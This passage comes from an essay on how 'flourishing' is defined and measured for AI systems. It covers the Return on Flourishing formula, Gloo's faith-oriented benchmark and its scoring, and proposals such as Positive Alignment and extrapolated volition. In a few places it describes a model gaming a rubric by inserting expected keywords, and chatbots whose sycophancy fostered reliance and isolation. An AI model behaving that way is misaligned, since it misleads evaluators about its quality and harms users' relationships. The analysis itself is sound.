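The formula compares flourishing before and after a firm introduces an AI system, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose workers' flourishing would have fallen by 3 points that year without the system, but falls by only 1 with it. The formula gives a negative return, although the system made the workers 2 points better off. Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere that evaluators should compare the result with what would have happened without the system, so the formula needs correcting to match.

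A ratio also favours small projects. A £1,000 scheme that adds 10 points has twice the return of a £100,000 scheme that adds 500, though the larger scheme does fifty times as much good. Financial returns have the same drawback, and a firm deals with it by asking what else it could do with the remaining £99,000.

For AI systems themselves, Ruan and colleagues propose the objective

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, engagement or output. They expect β to approach 1 once artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, has made goods abundant. They take this to mean that flourishing becomes the dominant objective. That doesn't follow from β alone. If profit runs into millions of pounds and flourishing runs from 0 to 10, profit still dominates at β = 1 unless α is tiny.

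They also say that Return on Flourishing is not ready to serve as a reward function, and that nobody should maximise it at the expense of people's rights. They would normally approve an AI project only if it met five conditions:

1. Its return is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
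4. The result survives changes in the weights, measures and time horizon.
5. No feasible alternative would do better.

Whether a project goes ahead depends largely on these conditions. Suppose a firm's workers score 7 in every dimension. After the firm adopts an AI system, they score 9 for finances, 8 each for physical and emotional well-being, 7 for planetary, 6 for spiritual and 5 for relational. With equal weights, their average rises from 7 to about 7.2, so the return is positive. The project would still fail if the relational threshold were 6, but would pass if it were 4. The formula cannot supply this threshold, and Ruan and colleagues want workers, regulators and others affected to help set it.

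Ruan and colleagues state that they have not calibrated the scheme's weights or run a field trial, and their worked example is hypothetical. In it, a service firm with about 2,000 affected jobs uses AI to raise output by 15% and cut errors by 12%, while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. An ordinary appraisal might approve the system, but the scheme would require a redesign, perhaps with guarantees of retraining and a share of the gains. That would change the decision, but a firm could reach the same result by protecting autonomy, security and meaning directly, without calculating a total.

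Because surveys are slow, Ruan and colleagues also want indicators that a company or government can track continuously, such as divorce and birth rates for relationships. If a rise in divorce counts as a loss, then so does the divorce of the Turn2us member who left an abusive husband. An official who sees the rate rise can ask why, but a system that maximised a score containing that rate would score higher by keeping her married.

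### A rubric for grading answers

Gloo, a company in Boulder, Colorado, has built a rubric called the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The company makes data and AI tools for faith-based and mission-driven organisations, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026). *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which covered the six Harvard domains plus "faith and spirituality".

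VanderWeele counts religious community only as a pathway to flourishing, whereas Hilliard and colleagues add faith as a constituent. They cite research which found that people in an active church tend to do better in other parts of life. That is a reason to think faith is a cause of flourishing, but only their other argument, that many people regard faith as essential to a good life, supports counting it as a constituent.

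The first version had 1,229 questions. About seven in ten had a fixed correct answer, and many of these came from existing tests of anatomy, nutrition, sociology and philosophy. One question about character asked whether two acts were clearly wrong by ordinary American standards of 2020: talking to one's mother on the phone for an entire shift, and helping a friend escape from prison. The other questions asked for advice, such as how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated.

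AI models grade the advice, each acting as an expert in one dimension. They answer 25 yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether the person could act on it, and add up the weighted results. The total can range from −103 to 32.5. Negative totals become 0, and positive totals are rescaled to a maximum of 100, so 13 becomes 40. A response that encourages harmful behaviour loses 100 points and therefore scores 0. A bare refusal also scores 0, so if a man asks how to go a month without eating, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that draws up a plan.

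A model gets three scores in each dimension: one for fixed-answer questions, one for advice in that dimension, and one for advice in other dimensions that the judge considers relevant. The geometric mean of the three is its score for the dimension, and the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores is its overall score. OpenAI's o3, for example, got 74, 43 and 25 for Faith, which gives ∛(74 × 43 × 25) ≈ 43. Its overall score of 72 was the highest of the 28 models, but below the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues chose somewhat arbitrarily. Faith was the weakest dimension, with an average of 35. Without it, o3 would have scored 78, so counting Faith as part of flourishing lowered its score by six points.

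The judges need checking too. One of them, GPT-4o mini, got only 6% of the fixed-answer character questions right, when guessing among four options would give about 25%. The question format may have caused the low score, and a model can grade advice well without passing such a test. But the score is a good reason to compare the model's grades with those of human experts, which Hilliard and colleagues listed as future work.

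Gloo later cut the set to 807 questions, more than half of them open-ended, and added a Christian version. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports results from December 2025 for 20 models, five of which were also in the first test.

| Model | First version, July 2025 | General version, December 2025 | Christian version, December 2025 |
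|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 84 | 67 |
| o4-mini | 66 | 78 | 62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59 | 74 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 68 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 65 | 51 |

All five models gained 12 to 15 points between the first version of the benchmark and the revised general version. Retraining probably doesn't explain the gains of the two Llama models, because Meta had released them for anyone to run. The changes to the benchmark probably account for most of the rise. The average for Faith went from 35 to 79, and Character became the weakest dimension at 66. A reader could therefore have concluded from the first version, but not from the revised one, that AI models are bad at supporting faith.

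The Christian version uses the same questions and calculates scores the same way as the general one, but its judges assess whether answers are grounded in scripture and Christian teaching. The average score is 61, compared with 78 on the general version. The Faith score is 31 points lower, while the Health score is only 5 points lower because Christian and secular advice about health largely agree.

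Skytland and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone struggling to forgive a close friend. One answer recommends forgiveness for the person's own healing and suggests a journal and a therapist. The other appeals to God's forgiveness and suggests prayer and a pastor. Both distinguish forgiving the friend from taking the friend back. The first answer does better on the general version, and the second does better on the Christian version.

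The choice of rubric also changes how the models rank. Grok 4 shared first place on the general version but came joint eighth on the Christian one, which Qwen3 235B led. A church and a secular counselling service could each choose the model that best promotes flourishing and end up with different ones. A definition can guide the decision here because each rubric specifies far more than the word "flourishing" does.

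Gloo says that models it has tuned with Christian material beat others by more than 30 points on its benchmark's Faith score. Gloo therefore has an interest in the results, which makes independent checks more valuable, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

The scores are not very stable either, so small gaps between models mean little. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives June 2026 results for 36 models, the best of which scored 84 on the general version and 78 on the Christian one. Between December and June, the share of one model's answers that the Faith judge considered relevant to faith rose from 24% to 39%, and Gloo is unsure why. GPT-5.2's score on the Christian version rose from 66 to 78 over the same period, while its general score moved only from 83 to 82. Gloo's comparison of models tested on both dates leaves out GPT-5.2, so the jump is unexplained.

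A high score shows that a model's answers match the rubric. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether the advice helps them flourish. The benchmark also tests one answer at a time. If the retired teacher asks a chatbot for company every evening, she may stop ringing her friends over the course of a year, even if each reply is warm, accurate and full of good suggestions.

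A rubric is fairly safe for describing answers but less safe as a training target, because the model is then trained to maximise its score. Under the Christian rubric, advice on a household budget can gain marks by mentioning stewardship. A model could learn to mention stewardship in every answer about money without helping anyone to be generous.

### A word for the system to interpret

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In one method, constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developer uses the results in training. If the principles include a word like "flourishing", how the model interprets it can shape the finished system.

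In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what the user wants now. It does not define flourishing, but it describes flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, moralising and paternalism as disrespectful, and honesty and support for real human connection as signs of care. Similarly, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec in October 2025 that directs its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on them.

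These examples are more useful to the teacher's chatbot than the general word "flourishing." They give it reason to encourage her when she mentions a friend and not to lecture her about how she spends her evenings. They leave open how often it should bring up her friends and what it should do if she says she prefers its company to theirs.

The general word is still useful for covering cases that nobody listed. Courts use "the best interests of the child" in this way. The phrase has no precise definition, but it directs a judge's attention to the child and away from the parents' quarrel. Judges also publish their reasons, and higher courts correct them. A chatbot, however, interprets "flourishing" in private conversations, where it may repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices.

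If a developer leaves "flourishing" undefined, the model will still learn a meaning for it from the texts and human ratings in its training. The Christian benchmark is useful evidence of that meaning, even for readers who reject its standard. Skytland and colleagues found that models tend to avoid religious commitments, favour individual autonomy and use the language of therapy, a pattern they call "procedural secularism". In one of their examples, a successful but unhappy person asks how to find a deeper purpose, and a typical answer recommends reflecting on one's values, keeping a journal and perhaps seeing a therapist. A monk and a therapist might disagree about whether that is good advice, and the answer in effect reflects the therapist's view.

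Skytland and colleagues infer that no model can be neutral about the good life. This seems right if neutrality means the answers suit every view equally well. But some answers leave more room for disagreement than others. A model could ask the unhappy person whether religion matters to her before recommending a pastor or a therapist, and people with very different ideas of flourishing could accept that.

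### Letting users decide what flourishing is

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes flourishing central to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its sixteen authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most of the field has focused on "negative" alignment, which prevents harm, as psychology once focused on mental illness. A model can avoid every listed harm and still flatter people, or give them quick answers when they wanted to understand something. Positive alignment would keep safeguards against harm and also make human flourishing a "technical target".

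They explain the difference using the mathematical idea of an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. Safety rules push a model away from bad attractors, such as manipulation, but leave a large range of behaviour that is merely not unsafe. Positive alignment would give the model good attractors to settle into. This explains why a goal can do more than a list of prohibitions. But it doesn't identify which attractors are good, since bad states can sustain themselves too, as with Bishop's networks.

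Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories, based on pleasure, desire, objective goods and the excellent exercise of human capacities. They decline to choose one because they expect the four to support one another. Virtues, for example, help people reach worthwhile goals, which brings them satisfaction and happiness. When the four do support one another, as they often do, a developer can ignore their differences. The joyless surgeon is an exception. If she asks an assistant whether to take a post that would let her save more lives but enjoy even fewer of her days, the four families may imply different answers.

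To deal with such conflicts, Laukkonen and colleagues let users and communities define flourishing, which they call "user-authored". They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her. A woman who asks an assistant to help her spend less time online has consented to a reminder at midnight, but if the company decides on its own that she should go to bed, it is imposing its values on her.

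Whether this makes "flourishing" a placeholder again depends on what the user asks for. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people will want an assistant that simply follows instructions. For these users, "support my flourishing" means "do what I say", and the word adds nothing. For the woman who wants to spend less time online, it means favouring her considered goals over her impulses. That rules out some designs that companies may find profitable, such as an app that learns what keeps her scrolling. So the proposal has some content, but it is mostly about who may decide and very little about what is good.

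The user-authored approach is also less neutral than it looks, because a system that serves whatever goals a person endorses on reflection is following a subjective theory of well-being. If the contented servant asks for help in becoming more useful to her employer, a user-authored assistant will help her, and it will mention her freedom only if she has shown interest in it. Someone who thinks freedom is good for her anyway will see this as a failure, while someone who worries about paternalism will see it as respect. An assistant could tell her about other ways of living and leave the choice to her. That may be the best compromise, but it assumes that knowing her options is good for her even if she didn't ask about them.

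Users and communities can also disagree. Suppose a religious school adapts a model to its values, and a 17-year-old pupil asks it whether she should leave the faith. If the community defines flourishing, the model should probably encourage her to stay, but if she defines it, the model should help her think the question through. Laukkonen and colleagues want both users and communities to keep the power to decide, and they favour many overlapping centres of oversight over a single authority. This makes it harder for one company to impose its views on everybody, but it does not settle which authority should prevail in the pupil's case.

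### A procedure in place of a definition

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman and colleagues try to give a system more information about what people value without giving it a theory of the good life. They think that a record of someone's choices reveals too little about her values, and that a sentence such as "I value friendship" is too easy to misread. They propose "thick models of value", which, as Laukkonen and colleagues summarise them, also represent the practices, roles and institutional norms that give a value its meaning.

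The teacher's phone may show that she watches videos every night until one. A system that learned only from her choices would offer her more videos. A thick model might record that she values being a good friend, which for her means noticing when someone is low and turning up without being asked. The system could then infer that a video call with a bereaved friend matters more to her than another hour of clips. It could also apply the same value to situations she has never described.

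A model of this kind shows what the teacher values, but not whether it is worth valuing. A model of the cheerful grass-counter could be just as detailed, with its own standards of careful counting. Edelman and colleagues also want institutions to change along with AI systems, because a perfectly obedient system can do harm if the company that runs it has bad goals. This requires combining the values of many people, and richer descriptions of those values may make conflicts easier to understand without resolving them.

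In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a procedure called coherent extrapolated volition for a far more powerful system. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. This avoids making one generation's values permanent. If the Athenians of Aristotle's day had built a machine to enforce their definition of the good life forever, it would probably have allowed slavery, which Aristotle defended.

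The proposal is close to an informed-desire theory applied to humanity as a whole, and it has similar difficulties. The result depends on how the system idealises people. The system would extrapolate in opposite directions from someone who wishes she were more devout and someone who wishes he were less credulous. Their wishes might never converge, and the procedure would then have nothing to act on where they disagree. Laukkonen and colleagues accept Yudkowsky's point that people's present wishes are a poor guide, but do not assume that human flourishing has a single endpoint for a system to discover.

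No one can carry out the procedure of extrapolated volition, either. A designer would have to guess what wiser people would want, and would base those guesses on present views about friendship, freedom and other goods. Extrapolated volition therefore doesn't help a developer choose objectives for a model due next month, and is most useful as a warning to leave room for correction.

### Whether to wait for a definition

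A sceptic may conclude that developers should set flourishing aside and concentrate on preventing harm. This would probably avoid more disputes about the good than promoting flourishing would, but not all of them. Laukkonen and colleagues grant that harm is easier to specify and that people with different values can agree on much of it, but they point out that judgements about harm also depend on values. Nearly everyone wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb. The same model may help to run a factory farm more efficiently, which some people think does great harm to animals.

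The sceptic's stronger worry is that a mistaken definition could become permanent or universal. A school with a poor definition affects only its own pupils, and parents can complain. More than a billion people use AI systems every month, according to figures that Laukkonen and colleagues cite, so a narrow idea of flourishing in a few widely used models could make people's lives more alike. They therefore want developers to keep revising their models' values. They also want those values to be stable enough to resist users who try to talk a model into something vicious, and they admit that the two aims are in tension. A model that never changes its idea of the good life is harder to corrupt with a good argument, but it also keeps its designers' errors.

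This is a strong argument against giving a powerful system a fixed formula to maximise, but a much weaker one against using the word "flourishing" in instructions that people can rewrite or in a rubric they can replace, as Gloo did within months.

Useful research can also start before anyone has settled on a definition. Ruan and colleagues describe a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those given more sycophantic ones ended up less satisfied with their in-person interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that counted return visits would call this a success. A follower of Aristotle, a list theorist and most hedonists would all see reason for concern, because they all think good relationships are either part of a good life or a major cause of one.

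There is still little evidence on whether people would be better off without chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI but mainly reported comparisons between kinds of chatbot. An earlier trial compared text with voice and other ways of using a chatbot, and had no group that went without one. Ruan and colleagues therefore call for trials in which some participants don't use AI at all. They also want researchers to measure more than loneliness. A man may feel no lonelier after a year with a chatbot, even though he spends fewer hours with his family and has fewer people to call when he is ill.

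Such a trial might find that a companion chatbot makes isolated widowers happier but that they see their neighbours less. VanderWeele and Teubner, who want companies to stop making most of these products, would regard the reduced contact as a serious harm. A hedonist would ask only whether the extra happiness lasts. The developer could offer the widowers a chatbot that encourages them to go out, but if they prefer the one that doesn't, the developer has to decide whose idea of a good life to build into the product.
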